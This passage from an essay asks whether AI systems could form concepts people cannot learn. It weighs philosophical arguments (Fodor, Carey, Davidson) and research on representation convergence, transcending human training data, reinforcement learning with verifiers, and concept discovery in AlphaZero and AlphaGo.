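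The comparison is suggestive, but people, unlike monkeys, accumulate concepts over generations and invent notations that let them work with quantities they can't picture. The limits of one unaided person are therefore a poor guide to what people can learn together. McGinn could still reply that extending what we can understand doesn't make it unlimited.

### Learning what one cannot yet say

Some researchers, including Rule and Piantadosi in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), reject Fodor's view. The most detailed alternative, which Clatterbuck and Gentry describe, is the psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn whole numbers. Children begin with the same two abilities as people without number words. They can track up to three or four objects exactly and estimate larger amounts, but neither ability is enough to represent exactly seven.

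Children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a list that means nothing to them. Between 24 and 30 months, they learn that "one" goes with single objects. If someone asks them for two, they still hand over two, three or four at random. They learn "two" six months to a year later, and "three" some months after that. At about three and a half, they stop having to learn each word separately and can match every number word they know to the right quantity. Carey thinks they have noticed an analogy between the list and the sets, in which moving to the next word corresponds to adding one object.

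Georges Rey objects that Carey's explanation is circular, because a child who can notice that each set has one more object than the last already has the concept Carey is trying to explain. Beck answers that the child needs only a procedure for matching words to sets, which can follow a rule the child doesn't represent. The child then gets the concept by noticing what the procedure does.

Clatterbuck and Gentry offer a more exact model of how this could happen. They picture concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions are features of things. As a working rule, they count a region as a natural concept if it is convex, which means that a straight line between any two members stays inside it. Suppose a learner hears one name for things at (1, 0) and (0, −1), and another for things at (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3). The second group forms a ring around the first. It isn't convex, because the line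 from (3, 0) to (−3, 0) runs through the middle of the first group. But the learner can construct a new dimension:

z = x² + y²

Now the inner things have z = 1 and the outer things have z = 9, so a boundary at z = 5 separates them. A grouping that was unnatural in the old space is now natural. Similarly, a child who arranges animals by appearance will put whales near fish, and hearing people call whales "mammals" gives her a reason to add a dimension that separates them. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two sets of concepts incommensurate when the natural concepts of one are not natural in the other.

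Fodor could reply that x and y define z, so the learner could have expressed z all along. Clatterbuck and Gentry answer that the learner didn't have to consider z as a hypothesis before constructing it, and that someone who started with the new dimension might be unable to recover the old ones. They allow that a complicated rule in the old space might be mathematically equivalent to one in the new space, but they think the change of space affects what the learner can easily learn next. Their model is a good answer to the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. It less clearly shows that the learner could, in principle, express more than before.

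Clatterbuck and Gentry also cite an experiment in which Livingstone and colleagues trained rhesus macaques to choose the larger of two arrays of up to 21 dots, and the later of two symbols from a list of 21. Each choice earned the monkeys as many pulses of juice as the chosen dots or symbol represented. Their accuracy depended on the size of the amounts when they compared dots, but not when they compared symbols. The monkeys could also compare dots with a symbol the first time they had to. Clatterbuck and Gentry suggest that the symbols turned a vague scale into a precise one, though they don't claim that children learn numbers in this way.

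The macaques would not have invented the symbols, but they could use them once people supplied them. People might acquire a machine's concepts the same way. But every way of learning makes some changes to a conceptual space easier than others, and there may be some that no amount of teaching would produce in a human brain. McGinn's conclusion could therefore be true even if Fodor's argument fails.

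### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

In 1974, Donald Davidson questioned whether we can make sense of a set of concepts entirely unlike our own. One of his targets was the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that scientists with competing frameworks always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes, because they use different concepts and methods. Davidson pointed out that Kuhn explained the older scientists' concepts in modern English, so those concepts must have been translatable.

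Davidson's main argument is that we have reason to regard sounds as speech only if we can interpret them. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she believes and what her words mean at the same time, which we can do only if we assume that she is right, by our standards, about most ordinary things. By this argument, we could not distinguish a machine whose concepts were completely untranslatable from one that produced noise. Davidson added that when translation fails only in part, we do not have to conclude that the speaker has different concepts rather than just different beliefs.

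Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 that what we could recognise doesn't determine what there could be. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand the theory of relativity, and a philosopher among them who reasoned as Davidson does would wrongly conclude that there was nothing there to understand.

A machine with a concept that people can't learn might still discuss most things in ordinary English. If it used one term that nobody could explain, and its predictions using that term turned out to be correct, we would have good reason to think the term meant something. People can also learn concepts without translating them into ones they already have, as children do with number in Carey's account. Davidson's argument is therefore strong against identifying a wholly alien set of concepts, but much weaker against identifying a single unlearnable concept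 in a system we mostly understand.

### Whether other learners would find our concepts

How strange a machine's concepts are likely to be depends partly on whether the world favours some concepts over others. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has proposed that it does. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners will arrive at much the same abstractions because most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone predicting what it will do to a distant piston needs only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure:

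P(distant effects | every molecule) ≈ P(distant effects | temperature, pressure, …)

Any learner that wants to predict the piston has a reason to keep the summary and discard the rest.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to doubt that advanced AI systems will share our concepts. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and people's choice among them may reflect human needs. Other concepts may be more useful than ours, or the basic structure of the world may be very different from our picture of it. The essay argues that these reasons apply to some concepts more than others. Our concepts in fundamental physics have changed greatly since the ancient Greeks, but our concept of a dog has not, so advanced systems will probably keep something like "dog" while inventing unfamiliar mathematics and physics. They may also invent concepts for particular purposes,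 just as nobody would need "pawn" without chess.

Even if Wentworth's hypothesis is true, a machine may find natural abstractions that people haven't found. These would summarize a world that people also live in, which makes it more likely that people could learn them.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is easier to test. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

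Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations were closest in the vision model. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

score = (number of neighbours in both sets) / 10

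If three of a picture's ten neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, the score is 0.3. The average score over all the pictures measures how well the models agree. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed better with vision models.

### Criticisms of the convergence evidence

Later studies raised doubts about what this agreement means. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more similar even if they have nothing in common. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of entries in a model's vectors. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model this way gives 288 chances of a lucky match, and deeper models give more.

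To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between a model's language ability and its agreement with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when they measured the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

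Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. With millions, a vision model's nearest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, the average overlap between their nearest matches fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of nearest matches they compared in proportion to the size of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable, so the models do share broad categories.

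Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer descriptions with the help of another model, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that the original trend partly continued among recent ones on tests of ordinary language, but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They kept the vision models fixed, so they can't say what would happen if both kinds improved together. They cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

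*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree on some relations across the whole collection as well as between close neighbours, but that they agree less when the test requires distances to match more exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original theory implies matching distances, whereas counting shared neighbours ignores distances. The main evidence therefore tested a weaker claim than the theory makes.

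All these studies are also limited as evidence about minds unlike ours. People took the pictures and wrote the captions, so the models might agree because both learned from what people notice, and not because the world itself favours certain concepts. The pictures mostly show things such as cars and animals, so the results give some support to the idea that different learners will share a concept of a car, but very little evidence about justice, proof or a concept that no one has yet had.

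### Superhuman and subhuman at once

AI systems can share our broad categories and still differ from us in ways that are hard to predict. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

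Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will progress along a single scale from below human level to above it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that any overall score would be arbitrary because there are so many kinds of goals and circumstances. Suppose one system scores 90 on law and 10 on counting, while another scores 50 on both. The systems tie if the two subjects are weighted equally. Doubling the weight of law raises the first system's average to about 63, and doubling the weight of counting instead lowers it to about 37, while the second system's average stays at 50.

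One of their examples concerns programs that recognise objects in pictures. Researchers can change a picture in a way that people can't see but that makes a program give an absurd answer. Critics took this as proof that the programs had not learned the concepts. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people don't notice. Such features may be among the simplest things that machines represent and people don't. Even so, a pattern that helps identify a dog in a photograph is much simpler than an abstraction like natural selection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the programs' errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack intelligence.

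They conclude that a bizarre failure or an excellent result on one kind of task is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. This supports testing the four senses of "exceed" separately, since a model could form a new mathematical concept and still apply an old one less reliably than a student. A failure is still good evidence about the ability the task tests, though, and if a model can't apply a rule consistently, success on other tasks doesn't change that.

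Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. This prediction doesn't follow from their argument about scales, because a system that did better than people at every task would score higher overall however anyone weighted the tasks. Such a system might still have only concepts that people could learn.

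## Whether training on human text sets a ceiling

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people write, so people's own abstractions might seem to set an upper limit on the model's. The argument for such a ceiling has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for matching the text that people write.
2. A model that matched it perfectly would write only what people would write.
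3. A model that writes only what people would write has no abstractions that people lack.

If all three are true, even perfect training produces a model with nothing but human abstractions.

The premise about training describes pretraining correctly, but post-training often rewards other things. The premise about a perfect match is ambiguous, because "people" could mean any one person or everyone together. If it means everyone, the model could still have a wider range of concepts than any one person. The last premise assumes a model represents no more than it writes.

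Real models also never match their data perfectly, and some of the differences might be improvements. Someone who thinks human text sets a ceiling can answer that nothing in pretraining favours improvements over mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the ceiling argument. They imagine several experts who answer questions, and a model that learns from the pooled answers. With k experts, a perfect imitator gives answer y to question x with the average of the experts' probabilities:

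P(y | x) = (P₁(y | x) + … + Pₖ(y | x)) / k

Researchers have used the term "transcendence" for when a model trained to imitate experts does better than every one of them. They proved this impossible only for the case where each expert is equally likely to answer each question and the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do. In that case, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

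### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose chess players face positions with four possible moves. Each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A model that chooses moves at the same rates also plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always chooses the players' most common move plays the best move every time.

Developers can make a model favour its most likely answers by lowering a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the best move starts at 40% and three other moves at 20% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or about 57%. At 0.25 it is about 84%, and near zero it is almost 100%.

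Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models saw the moves and results but not the rules, and each learned only from players rated up to a certain level. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

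Much of the improvement came from avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers suggest the third model failed because, although a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. The stronger players' games also contained less variety in common positions, so there was less for averaging to correct.

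Averaging fails when many experts make the same error. If 40% of players choose a blunder and only 20% choose the best move, a model that always plays the most common move will never play the best one. That is worse than faithful imitation, which would play the best move 20% of the time. If most people who mention 91 think it is prime, the most common answer will also be wrong.

This kind of transcendence makes a model more reliable, but it doesn't require a new concept. In a familiar position, the model plays a move that many players already choose. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model has to treat similar positions alike, which takes some abstraction. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the players lacked that abstraction, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the model found solutions a human expert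 couldn't devise.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also benefit from experts who know different things. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If questions are split evenly between the two subjects, each expert is right half the time. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates them faithfully is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on both subjects, so it beats both experts overall without any change of temperature. If both experts wrote equally often about each subject, the model would be right only 50% of the time.

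Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection". They distinguish it from "skill denoising", or averaging out mistakes, and "skill generalization", or answering questions that no single expert could answer. They tested all three by training models on paragraphs written by simulated experts. The people and places in the paragraphs were invented so that the models couldn't already know the facts.

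| Type of transcendence | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts make different mistakes | Over 80% of answers right after learning from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know | Nearly all answers right with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts |
| Generalization | Facts from different experts fit into a shared structure | 34% of answers right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts |

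In the generalization test, one expert might know that Ada's teacher was Boris, and another that Boris was born in Lund, but neither could say where Ada's teacher was born. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but usually failed to combine them. Training it on more questions of this form helped, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised its score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

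The answer about Ada's teacher would be new to every expert, though it combines concepts they already have, those of a teacher and a birthplace. Combining familiar concepts can achieve more than this, as it did with natural selection. The experiment doesn't test whether a model could do anything similar, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting what the writer did not understand

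People sometimes record things they can't explain, and a model that learned to predict those records might have to understand more than the writer did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a model trained only on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict the positions of Mars the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal.

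Brahe never worked out the laws behind Mars's motion, but Johannes Kepler later used his records to discover that the planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on Brahe's journal would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped it predict Mars, whether or not Brahe understood how Mars moves. A perfect model of the journal would write exactly what Brahe wrote, but it might represent something about Mars that he didn't know. If so, the last premise of the ceiling argument is false.

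The example depends on having the right data. Kepler gave up a theory that used a circular orbit because it disagreed with some of Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. With less careful records, he would have had no reason to reject it. Weather records and experimental results also contain patterns that the people who wrote them down may not understand, but most text isn't data of this kind.

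It also depends on whether the training algorithm finds the underlying law or another way to predict, such as the combinations of circles that astronomers used before Kepler. Finding the law might reduce the training loss very little. Suppose a rough theory narrows each of a thousand journal entries to eight equally likely values, and an exact theory narrows each to two. The exact theory lowers the loss by two bits per entry, or 2,000 bits altogether. If a modern model's total loss over a trillion tokens were two trillion bits, that reduction would be a billionth of the total.

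Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a model could in principle surpass people in this way. They treat it as a separate question whether current designs, training methods and data are adequate. They mention studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Even if a model acquired Kepler's concept, its answers might not show it. If someone asked why Mars sometimes appears to move backward, the most likely continuation in a text from 1601 would be an explanation people gave at the time. Researchers would have to find the concept in the model's activations, or train the model further to give correct explanations instead of likely ones. Still, pretraining alone could produce a new concept this way, though there is little evidence that it has.

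### Learning from a verifier

The premise that a model learns by matching human text does not hold when the model is trained against a verifier. In Go, the rules serve as the verifier because they determine who has won. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, surpassed the best human players, and that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, surpassed AlphaGo.

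In a common method for language models, the model attempts each mathematics or programming problem several times and the verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

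If all eight attempts fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that these are the problems where the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or just makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with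 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and a second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the original solves 16%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

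Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but leave open whether longer training or better exploration could do more.

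*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems on which a small model's usual answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model had solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. The same paper found that longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught some models to reason only forwards, some only backwards and some both ways, then applied reinforcement learning. Models that knew both strategies learned which one suited each type of problem. Models that knew only one got better at using it on longer problems but didn't discover the other.

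Reinforcement learning seems to do more than make a model favour its likeliest solutions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model with 4 billion weights and raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Making the original model favour its own likeliest solutions gave no consistent improvement.

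So the original model could write most of a good solution but needed help at a few points. This help had a large effect because each new token affected everything after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, produced about a third of the gain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can create a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a chain of five independent steps only about 0.24% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 70%, it completes the chain about 17% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in artificial systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some chains that had been practically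 unsolvable for them, and a model's success rate on a chain was closely related to the product of its success rates on the steps.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an ability. The untrained model in the five-step example has only about a 27% chance of succeeding even once in 128 attempts, but about a 91% chance in 1,000. Someone who allows enough attempts will say that it already had the ability. That claim becomes less reasonable for long chains. With 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 30% of the time would essentially never succeed, while one that gets each right 99% of the time would succeed about 60% of the time. This matters for mathematical proofs, which can have many steps. But Wang and colleagues accept that the training may not add new knowledge, and a longer chain of familiar steps doesn't necessarily involve a new concept.

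Models can also learn from solutions they didn't produce. Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the original models did, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions. These results show that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that a model can discover the new methods by itself.

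The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions contrary research, in which reinforcement learning led to solutions absent from the original model. Overall, the evidence favours the view that short training on small models mainly improves their use of what they have already learned. Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about much more capable systems, such as those that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026.

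### When generating and checking leads to discoveries

Developers can have a model generate candidate solutions, keep those that a verifier accepts, retrain the model on them, and repeat. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses when such a loop finds new knowledge. It proves that a loop meeting four conditions will eventually find every item in a finite set, such as all the proofs up to a certain length.

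| Condition | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The system keeps every genuine discovery | It forgets what it has found |
| Each undiscovered item keeps a sufficient chance of appearing | It stops exploring and misses some items |
| The verifier accepts genuine items often enough | It rejects discoveries |
| The verifier never accepts a false item | Errors build up and can influence later training |

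A system can't find something it has no chance of generating, unless retraining or outside help extends its range. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some chance, so the practical limit is what a model might produce with the computing power available. Retraining can raise this limit by making individual steps more reliable, as in the experiment with chains of operations.

Retraining can also narrow the range of methods a model tries. Suppose each round doubles the odds of a method the verifier has accepted, relative to one the model has yet to try. After 20 rounds, those odds have grown about a millionfold, and the model may never try the other method. Avestimehr and colleagues show that developers can prevent this narrowing by pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round. This keeps the model exploring whatever that distribution includes, but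 adds nothing from outside it.

The verifier's mistakes matter more as discoveries become rarer. If half of all candidates are false, consider a verifier that accepts every true candidate and one false candidate in a thousand. When 10% of candidates are real discoveries, about 0.5% of the apparent discoveries it accepts are false. When only 0.05% of candidates are real discoveries, half of the apparent discoveries are false. This is a much greater problem for laboratory tests than for formal proofs, which a computer can check almost perfectly.

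Discoveries may also get harder as a model makes more of them. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the chances of generating each item fall off according to a power law, so some items are much easier to generate than others. The effort needed to find D items then grows in proportion to D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, finding ten times as many items takes about a hundred times as much effort. People can help by checking candidates, contributing their own, or directing the model towards ideas it would otherwise be very unlikely to try.

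This analysis applies better to finding proofs than to forming concepts. It treats discoveries as separate items in a fixed set, and Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture changes in how people conceive of a problem.

### Better performance and new concepts

Averaging and selection can make a model more accurate or knowledgeable than any of the people it learned from, but they don't give it concepts that those people lack. Combining ideas and predicting poorly understood records could both produce new concepts. However, the experiments on combination tested only simple facts, and the Mars example is hypothetical.

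A verifier can reward the use of a new concept that it wasn't built to recognise. Bombelli used the square root of −1 to solve x³ = 15x + 4, but anyone can check his answer of 4 using ordinary numbers, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 are both 64. A program that checked only answers would have rewarded his method, while one that checked every step by the accepted rules of his time would have rejected it. Modern proof checkers let users define new mathematical objects, so they would accept Hamilton's definition of complex numbers as pairs of real numbers. But they would also accept many useless definitions, so a model would have to learn which concepts are worth having from the problems those concepts help it solve.

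This makes reinforcement learning with a verifier the most promising way past the ceiling in mathematics, although most experiments so far show models improving at methods they already had. Justice has no comparable verifier. If people judge which answers a model is rewarded for, a new idea about justice has to persuade them before training can reinforce it.

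## Concepts found in machines and taught to people

A machine trained against a verifier might form a concept that nobody has had. Success at its task would not prove this, because the machine might just use familiar ideas more accurately than people do. Researchers would need to find the concept inside the machine and teach it to someone, which involves showing four things:

1. A direction in the network's activations corresponds to the concept.
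2. Changing the activations along that direction changes the machine's decisions as predicted.
3. The concept is absent from what people have done or written.
4. People who learn the concept can solve new problems that they couldn't solve before.

A direction that met only the first three conditions might be an unlearnable concept, or just a quirk of the network.

A study of chess has come closest to meeting all four. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero and taught some of them to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero is not a language model. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games or text.

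### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that human players don't have.

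The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's network could contain concepts new to people. They gave it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which its activations varied. In one late layer, there were 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The positions varied in almost the same number of ways, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters', so more varied positions don't seem to explain the gap. But an extra direction may not represent anything meaningful, so this result shows only that new concepts were possible.

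To find particular concepts, the researchers compared a continuation that AlphaZero's search favoured with one it rejected. If AlphaZero favours a plan because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present in the activations along the favoured continuation. They therefore looked for a vector v, other than zero, such that after every move t

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ is the activation along the favoured continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation along the rejected one. Suppose a tiny network has activations of (4, 2, 1) and then (5, 1, 2) along the favoured continuation, and (1, 2, 3) and then (2, 3, 2) along the other. The vector (1, 0, 0) meets the condition, because 4 is greater than 1 and 5 is greater than 2. Many other vectors would too, so the researchers preferred those that relied on few of the network's units. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece,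 they reversed the inequality.

Most of the vectors were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that exemplified the concept, trained the weaker version to copy AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, mostly because the researchers kept only those on which the weaker version had rarely chosen AlphaZero's move before training.

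They then gave each remaining concept a novelty score:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means the directions found in AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than those found in human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive regardless of how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

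The novelty score measures how people have played, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster might understand a concept but seldom get a chance to use it. So the score is better evidence that a concept was rarely used than that nobody knew it.

The evidence that the new concepts affect AlphaZero's decisions is also indirect. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers found that strengthening a concept in AlphaZero's activations changed its moves, but they used concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors for the new concepts distinguish plans AlphaZero favours from plans it rejects, but this doesn't prove they cause the choice.

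### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for these puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

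| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but scores can only change by whole puzzles, and any set of changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the statistical evidence is weaker than they suggest.

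One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, this made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less.

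Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The combination surprised them, and the grandmaster who studied this concept called part of another plan based on it "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. A combination can be a new concept, but it should then apply to cases unlike the first one. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so it is hard to say what the grandmaster learned.

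The players might instead have learned something more general. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves, they might have started to consider quiet moves and sacrifices they would normally dismiss. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. The researchers could have tested this with a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. They made a similar comparison when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not when teaching people.

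The study is good evidence that top players can quickly learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. It involved four players, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go players have learned from machines without anyone extracting concepts from a network. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Silver says the idea is now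 part of Go knowledge.

He also describes how AlphaGo Zero, over 40 days of self-play, discovered the standard sequences for the corners of the board that people had refined over thousands of years. It later abandoned some of these for sequences of its own. He says professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in top competitions.

This is a developer's account, but there is other evidence. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that people's play improved significantly because of AlphaGo's innovations. It also cites a study of opening moves that found subtler changes, which looked less alien when compared with the game's history.

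Players can copy a good move without understanding the idea behind it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that some general concept led AlphaGo to play move 37, and say that nobody yet understands it. Silver could still be right that players now accept such moves. To find out whether players also have the concept, researchers would have to test them in unfamiliar positions, including some where a fifth-line shoulder hit like move 37 would be a mistake.

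### Passing a machine's discovery on

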